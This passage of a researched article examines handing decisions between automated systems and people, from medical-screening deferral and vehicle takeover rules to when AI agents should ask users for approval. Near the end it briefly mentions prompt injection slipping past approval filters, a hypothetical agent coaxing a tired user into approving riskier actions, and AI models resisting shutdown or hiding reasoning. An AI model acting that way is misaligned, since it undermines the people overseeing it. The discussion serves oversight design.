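| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

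CoDoC also reduced the radiologists' workload by about two thirds. One version cut false alarms from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, or about a fifth, though the paper's summary gives 25%. The version that detected more cancers is less clearly an improvement. The researchers counted a loss of up to five points as acceptable, but in screening even one point affects many women. About 16 in every 1,000 women in this group had cancer, so this version would detect roughly one more cancer for every 2,000 women and raise about 20 more false alarms.

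Deferral can't help if the AI's confidence doesn't indicate where clinicians do better. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on confidence scores could have made a significant difference.

All these results come from combining an AI's answers with earlier decisions by clinicians who did not know that any system would pass them cases. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

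### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious arrangement on patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The AI also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

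*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results, in which 29% more cancers were found in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But the extra detections might include tumours that would never have caused harm, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round.

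*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just under the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so screening with AI counts as no worse, but the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

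MASAI is much stronger evidence than CoDoC's test on old records, but it tested a smaller change. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports letting an AI decide how much human attention a case gets, rather than letting it clear women by itself. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of helping radiologists read them. It sorted them using a simple threshold that ignored the radiologists' individual strengths.

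Even a simple threshold needs checking when the manufacturer updates the AI. *Performance across different versions* applied two versions of MASAI's AI to past mammograms. The version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Neither version gave a 10 to more than about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, so under MASAI's rule most of these would have gone to only one radiologist.

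### What to tell the person

When a system defers a case to a person, its designer has to decide whether to tell the person that it deferred and whether to show its best guess. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested both choices with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because wind or heat triggered the camera. The study's model deferred about 1% of images. Its accuracy was 97.8% on the images it kept and 57.7% on those it deferred.

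The researchers showed 198 people 80 deferred images each and asked whether each image contained an animal. They chose the images so that the model's guess was right for exactly half. Each person saw 20 images with each of four kinds of message. The paper gives the figures in the left column, and those in the right column follow from its averages.

| People's accuracy | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
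|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a hard image and concentrate, though they didn't measure how long people looked at the images.

Showing people the model's guess without the notice did more harm than good, even though the guess was right half the time. Their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the images the model got right but fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People who saw no messages already agreed with the model on 70% of the images it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so its wrong guesses could change more answers.

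The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task. A guess that is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question contains no information, so hiding it made sense here. In the invented example, the system is right about 60% of the cases it defers, so a person who knew when to use its answers could benefit from seeing them.

Telling people that a system is deferring to them can also have side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with sudden respiratory failure in written cases. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI scored each condition separately. For about half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

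On the conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Replacing the scores with the message recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Everyone who saw the message had first ticked a box to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition, but some may still have read a missing score as a low one.

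The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong score. A real system would let some wrong scores through, so it would probably recover less accuracy. They add that in respiratory failure, too little treatment may do more harm than too much.

### Does the person stay as accurate?

The rule needs an estimate of the person's accuracy, normally taken from past records. If that accuracy falls once the system is in use, the best cutoff changes. Suppose the person in the invented example becomes four percentage points less accurate on every kind of case. Deferring the last 400 cases now gives 916 correct decisions, fewer than the 919 from deferring only the last 100. The middle 300 cases are no longer worth deferring, even if reviews are free.

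One reason for such a fall would be loss of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The clinics used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

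Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says the heavier workload could explain the result, and that three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

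A loss of unaided skill may not be the only cause, because it wouldn't by itself explain a lower rate on days when the doctors had the AI's help. On those days they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance.

Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. The less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the first and last figures were about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors'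 results don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, which would be almost as large as the Polish decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre in Japan, also found no decline in detection during colonoscopies without AI.

None of these studies tested deferral, which could affect skill more. A doctor with a detection aid still examines every patient, but one who receives only deferred cases stops practising on routine ones. That would be a large change in mammography, because radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week and most show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

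Deferral also reduces people's workload. Bondi and colleagues estimated that with their model, people would have to check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take three hours instead of 302. But the 302 hours are based on ten seconds for every image, and the researchers estimated that an easy image takes only one. If easy images take one second, people could check all the images in about 33 hours, so deferral would save about 90% of the time instead of 99%.

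The same arithmetic matters for staffing. If a deferred case takes five to ten times as long as a routine one, a system that defers the hardest 10% of cases still leaves reviewers with 36% to 53% of the original work. An agency that kept only 10% of its reviewers would give each of them roughly four or five times their previous workload. Any errors they made by rushing would fall on the cases that most needed human judgment.

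An agency has to keep measuring its reviewers' accuracy after the system arrives to notice such a decline. It could also send them an unmarked random sample of the routine cases to keep them in practice and to reveal the system's confident errors. In the invented example, sending 30 of the 600 routine cases would lose two or three correct decisions if the person's answers were final, and none if the agency used them only to check the system. But reviewers who knew that some cases were routine might concentrate less on every case, since Bondi and colleagues' participants did better when they knew that the model had deferred.

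## How can a driver or pilot take over safely from an automated system?

When an automated system hands over control, a driver or pilot may have only seconds to work out what is happening and respond, because the car or aircraft keeps moving. A system that defers a single case, such as a mammogram, usually leaves the person time to think, because the image doesn't change while they decide. Handoffs during a continuing task also tend to come at a bad moment, because automation usually disengages when conditions are unusual.

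### Why watching is poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a person who has been watching a machine is badly placed to take over from it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the automation and step in when it failed.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but found that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

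Skills also fade without use, which makes taking over harder. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after months of monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced one would. Yet a takeover usually requires more skill than normal operation, because something has gone wrong.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build, so someone who has to act at once does not have one. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

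Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument by having people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They measured people's situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on around them. When the expert system failed, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. Awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept over the task. The researchers concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving information. If so, giving people a button to take over isn't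 enough to keep them ready to use it.

### The steps of a takeover

In a safe takeover, the system first detects that it is near its limit and alerts the person. The person turns their attention to the task, understands the situation and acts. Finally, it has to be clear who is now in control.

The system can fail at the first step by not detecting that it has reached its limit, much as a chatbot can give a wrong answer confidently. It can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If a tyre slowly loses air and the car begins to pull to the left, automatic steering can keep the car straight until it can correct no further. The driver then takes over a car that is already swerving. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

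An alert can come too late, or the person can miss it, especially if it is only a light on the dashboard. A person who notices it may still not be ready to act, because they are holding a phone or have their seat tilted back. Once ready, they may misread the situation, including what the automation itself is doing. A presentation on situation awareness by SA Technologies gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 3.3 degrees is only about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times too fast.

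People who understand the problem can still brake or steer too hard. If nobody confirms the change of control, the person and the system may each leave the task to the other, or both may try to do it. Bainbridge compares this to a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

### An abrupt handoff

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to the final report of the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly the Airbus A330 by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after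 the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The first steps of this takeover worked. The automation detected that it could not continue, and the pilots noticed at once that they had control. But they never recognised the stall, although the speed readings recovered within about a minute and a stall warning sounded for most of another minute. The warning later misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

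The pilots also failed to confirm who had control. At one point the second pilot announced that he was taking over, and the first took control back almost immediately without saying so. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so their situation was close to the one Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier.

### A failure of monitoring

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation did not detect in time that it had reached its limit. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

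The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in delay meant to prevent false alarms held back its response for another second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and had looked up only about a second before impact.

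The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. The company had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The remaining person had to stay alert through hours of mostly uneventful driving, which Bainbridge thought nobody could do.

The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty about what the software had detected, but the software did not alert the operator to that uncertainty.

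### What the rules require of a car

Engineers grade automated driving by how tasks are divided between the car and the driver. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. The United Nations classes driver assistance systems as level 2. At level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals them to. The Tempe operator's job resembled level 2 supervision, even though Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself.

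*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that can stay in their lane for long periods without help from the driver. They may drive themselves this way at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. When the event is unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must request one as soon as it detects the problem. The car uses a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must strengthen the warning and include a physical signal such as vibration, unless the car is stationary. Meanwhile it keeps driving, although it may slow down.

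If the driver does not respond to the request to take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally at least ten seconds after the request. If there is a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. It turns on its hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach. A car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during this manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

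A car travelling at a steady 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres per second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. Stopping from that speed at 4 metres per second squared takes another 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 163 metres.

| Distance travelled since the request | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 seconds, when the warning must be stronger | 67 m | 144 m |
| After 10 seconds, when the car may begin to stop | 167 m | 361 m |
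| When the car has stopped | 201 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the car therefore has to ask the driver to take over at least half a kilometre before a motorway exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently. But it would reach a fallen load 200 metres ahead in 5.5 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds were up, so the regulation leaves the car responsible until the driver takes over. The car must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and it may brake as hard as necessary to avoid a collision.

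The car also has to check that the driver is fit to take over. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of readiness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond to a warning within 15 seconds, the car has to issue a takeover request. Any film playing on the car's built-in screen stops when the request begins, but this rule doesn't cover handheld phones.

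When the car asks the driver to take over and the driver takes hold of the wheel, automated driving ends only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The car then signals that the system is off. It must not switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed, because that could leave the driver unsure what the car was still controlling.

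These requirements come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks the regulation, summarises four later supplements without mentioning any change to the timings. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the EU, the UK and Japan but not the United States or China.

### How long drivers take

Ten seconds seems generous compared with measured take-over times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. It counted take-over time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

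To find out what made people slower, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Increase in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s |
| First takeover instead of the second | 1.00 s |
| No takeover request | 0.58 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s |
| Visual request only, without sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
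| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s |

The starred results come from five or fewer experiments each. The effect of holding a device is better supported, and equals 48 metres of travel at 130 km/h. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms into position than to notice and process the request. The driver's age had no consistent effect.

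A longer takeover can be better. Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, and an earlier review of 11 studies linked longer time limits with better driving after the takeover. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, while according to another, ten seconds is adequate. Very fast responses sometimes involved dangerous braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself, and suggest giving drivers more warning, for instance with longer-range sensors.

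The average also leaves out the drivers who matter most for safety, those who never respond, because the experiments usually had no time to record for them. If 999 drivers respond in three seconds and one is asleep, the average is still three seconds. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a slow reaction can't hurt anyone, and only five used real cars. For these reasons, the researchers say their results can't show how much time is safe.

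Practice may also make the results too optimistic. Most of the experiments tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were probably not the person's first. A driver who has to take over once a year will be more like a first-time participant, and drivers will get less practice as cars become more reliable.

### Showing drivers the car's uncertainty

A car could help drivers prepare by showing its level of confidence before they have to take over. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator, where the automated car drove through snow. One condition was ordinary automated driving. In the other, drivers saw a continuous display of seven bars showing how well the car could cope.

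Drivers who saw the display trusted the car less than the others did, but they kept using it and took over faster when necessary. They also spent more time looking away from the road, apparently because they could use the display to judge when they needed to look up.

But a driver who relies on the bars and looks at the road less often is less able to catch an error that the car makes with full confidence.

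In another simulator experiment, *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, drivers who saw a symbol when the car was uncertain trusted the automation more than drivers who had no such information. They also understood better that it could fail, and had more time left before a collision when it did. Both this display and the one in the previous experiment improved takeovers, but the previous one lowered trust. The experiments used different displays, driving conditions and measures, any of which could explain the conflicting results on trust.

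Information about uncertainty becomes a burden if people have to keep looking at it. In another simulator experiment, a visual display of uncertainty led to safer takeovers but increased people's workload and interfered with their other tasks. A driver who had to check a gauge every few seconds would lose much of the benefit of level 3 driving.

In a recent study by Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 50 people watched real driving videos twice a day for three days, with displays showing an automated car's level of certainty about nearby pedestrians and vehicles. The study could track trust and perceived safety for longer than a single simulator session, but the participants weren't driving, so it couldn't test how well people take over.

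### When nobody can take over

Designers can avoid the handoff by making the system handle its own failures. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the simplest solution where stopping is easy and cheap. A car can often stop and a software agent can often pause, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so someone or something must stabilise it.

Car regulation is beginning to cover vehicles with no driver to fall back on. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to allow for vehicles without traditional driver controls. According to the United Nations (2026), a draft regulation on automated driving will count as adopted six months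 after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the relevant agreement object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157.

In 1983, Bainbridge ruled out relying on a person to handle failures that develop within a few seconds. The response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

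## When should an AI agent stop and ask?

An AI agent carries out a task itself, for instance by operating a web browser or writing and running code. Unlike a car at speed, it can usually wait for an answer, so its designers have to decide when a question is worth interrupting a person.

### How an agent differs from an adviser

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user has a chance to notice before anything happens, but an agent may act on its own wrong answer and build further steps on it. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one uncorrected error spoils the result, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the person catches an error at step 2, little work has to be redone, but catching the same error at step 50 may mean redoing almost everything.

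Some actions also can't be undone. An agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't recall an email from a customer's inbox. The person may also be away, since a main reason to use an agent is to do something else while it works.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by what is left for the user to do.

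| Level | User's role | When the agent involves the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | At every decision | Direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Often, as both plan and carry out steps | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | When it needs preferences or expertise | Pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | When it is blocked or about to do something consequential | Approve, refuse, supply a password |
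| 5 | Observer | Never | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

Agents at neighbouring levels can stop at the same moment and ask for different things. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is about to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it picks a casual format with bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

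Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and that it need not rise with the agent's ability. Developers could require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest first having the agent work alone, then adding user approvals, then user advice, until it completes enough of its tasks. This finds the least help the agent needs to succeed, but it may need more help to be safe. For example, an agent that finishes 95% of its tasks alone could still delete the wrong files in the other 5%.

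### The handoff points in a working system

Control can pass between agent and person when they agree on a plan, the agent asks a question, the agent seeks approval, the person interrupts, or the agent reports its result. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that includes all five.

The system drafts a plan as a short list of steps in plain English and does not act until the user accepts it. The user can edit the steps, which helps when they have information the agent lacks. For example, if the plan is to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, the user can point out that only the manufacturer sells the official one.

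During the task, a lead agent assigns each step to a specialised agent or to the user. It is instructed to try the other agents before asking the user for help. The researchers chose this wording through informal trials because they had no record of the right moments to interrupt someone. Developers of systems that defer single cases to a person can learn from thousands of past X-rays with known diagnoses, but nobody has a comparable record for agents.

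The developers sort actions into three kinds to determine which need the user's approval. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks first. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the system proceeds without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model assesses whether each click needs approval.

The user can also pause the agent and take over its browser, then hand it back. When the agent finishes, the user sees the answer and the actions that led to it, and can ask follow-up questions.

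### What the tests found

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions that require web searches, calculations or reading files. A second language model played the user, with a human-written plan for solving each question and instructions not to give away the answer.

Working alone, the agents completed 30.3% of the tasks. With the simulated user they completed 51.9%, although they asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and it supplied the final answer itself in the 18% of tasks where the agents produced none, so some of the gain came from the user finishing the work. With a simulated user that had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, the agents completed 42.6%.

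The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates are out of date. The researchers call the results a lower bound on the value of human help because real people can step in whenever they like, but real people can also be unavailable or make mistakes.

Twelve people then tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. Half of them thought it didn't need to ask before adding items to a shopping cart, though people wanted it to ask before paying. Five wanted it to ask more questions when a request was vague. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or refusing an action, presumably because they often wanted to approve it with changes.

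Some participants accepted results they had reason to doubt. One noticed that the agent was not getting aquarium prices from the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

### When a question is worth its cost

The rule for deferring a case can be adapted to agents by counting the cost of undoing a mistake. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong and the person would correct it, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and a the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

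p × L > a.

Suppose p, the chance of a wrong guess, is 5%, and answering takes the person two minutes. If a wrong guess takes ten minutes to undo, going ahead without asking loses half a minute on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If it takes an eight-hour day to undo, the average loss is 24 minutes, so the agent should ask.

If the person is away for two hours, the agent has nothing else to do, and a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of work, then asking wastes about 120 minutes, and under the rule the agent should go ahead with the risky step. But the agent usually has better options. It can ask at the start, while the person is still there, or do other steps while it waits. It can also make the step reversible, for instance by saving an email as a draft, which lowers L instead of p.

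The rule depends on the accuracy of its estimates. An agent that is confidently wrong will set p too low, and some losses fall on people other than the user, such as customers who receive a mistaken email.

### Why asking more often can protect less

A cautious developer might have the agent ask before every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to this by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asks for approval before every file write and command, so a user can't start a large task and walk away.

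People who receive many requests, nearly all harmless, tend to stop reading them, much as Bainbridge's plant operators could not keep watching a process in which little happened. In an invented example, an agent makes 200 requests in a day, two of them harmful, and a tired reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones. The developer then adds a filter that automatically approves most requests and forwards 20 to the reviewer, including, on average, 90% of the harmful ones. With fewer requests to read, the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones it forwards.

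| | No filter | Filter, alert reviewer | Filter, reviewer still tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the person sees | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful requests among them | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of these the person catches | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 0.6 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.46 |

With the filter, the reviewer sees a tenth as many requests and stops more than twice as many harmful actions. That improvement depends entirely on the reviewer becoming more alert. The filter lets some harmful actions through without review, so a reviewer who stays as tired as before would stop slightly fewer than without it. To match the original catch rate of 30%, the reviewer must catch a third of the harmful requests that the filter sends for review (0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3).

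The person may be more alert, because harmful requests now make up one in 11 of those they see instead of one in 100, and someone who regularly finds a real problem has more reason to keep looking. A developer would have to measure how much people improve, for example by planting harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse.

Claude Code's auto mode is a filter of roughly this kind. Before each action runs, a classifier checks it for signs of damage, such as mass deletion of files. Willison, a software developer, thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that in 11% of cases auto mode would still not have prevented the action.

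Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A filter's record on accidents is a poor guide to how well it will stop these attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until a harmful action looks harmless. The person approving the agent's actions can be manipulated in a similar way. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with its own goals could gradually get a bored user to approve riskier actions.

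### What people do with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

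Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure how closely users were watching. If experienced users set longer tasks, they would have more time to interrupt each turn, and the interruption rate could rise even if they watched no more closely. People who found the agent frustrating may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

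On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, though Anthropic concedes that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Only 11% of the agent's stops were to seek approval. It more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking earlier.

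In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is right, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would ask about eight times per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read each request properly. But the estimate relies on Claude's classifications, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where earlier versions are usually easy to restore. Agents that handle payments or write to customers probably take irreversible actions more often.

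### Reviewing the finished work

A person can check the result instead of supervising each step. Programmers already do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague can review before they take effect.

Agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), named for this problem, studied a company with a mandate to double its output. If a company's pull requests doubled and its reviewers had no more time, each change would get half as much attention.

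Each change may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. If a team's output doubled and all of it came from AI, its reviewers would face about 2.2 times as many rounds.

Many teams seem to respond by reviewing less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, and the people who took part were often giving the agent instructions rather than judging its work. A manager who counted comments could therefore overestimate the amount of human oversight.

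*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. These organisations may be stricter than GitHub projects in general. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Human review was least common among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once and probably leave the most work to them. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

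### What a handoff message should contain

A person who returns to an agent's work after an hour has lost track of it. Participants in the Magentic-UI study disagreed about how easy it was to catch up. One relied on the system's summaries, another found it hard to tell what the agent had done, and two suggested adding a summary of where each task stood.

A good message gives the person what they need to decide without reconstructing the whole task: what the agent has done, what it is unsure about, what the person can still undo, and what decision it needs. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new booking system. It could stop with "Continue? Yes/No", which nobody could answer sensibly without investigating. Or it could write:

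"I have copied 4,800 of 5,000 appointments. The other 200 each have a phone number that matches more than one patient. I could match them by name, but I expect about ten to be wrong. I haven't changed the old system, so you can still go back to it. The next step is to text patients, and I can't unsend those texts. Should I match the 200 by name, or leave them for your staff and text everyone else?"

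The doubt here applies only to 200 named records, so the staff know where to look. The agent also asks before the irreversible step and offers an option beyond yes or no. If it had several questions, it could put them in one message, as two of the Magentic-UI participants preferred.

This format is a reasonable guess based on what users asked for, but it may have a weakness because the agent writes the summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the summary will probably repeat the mistake. Several participants checked the agent's account against screenshots of the pages it had visited. A message should therefore link to records that the software makes automatically, such as the list of copied appointments.

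### Developers' rules and agents' behaviour

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models, meant to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

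Anthropic's autonomy study addresses a different moment, when the task itself is ambiguous. The company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions in that case and encourages other developers to do the same. It also argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. An agent needs a rule for asking about vague requests because it could otherwise spend hours on the wrong task, even if it always stops on command. It also needs a rule for stopping, since an agent that asks about vague requests could still resist being shut down.

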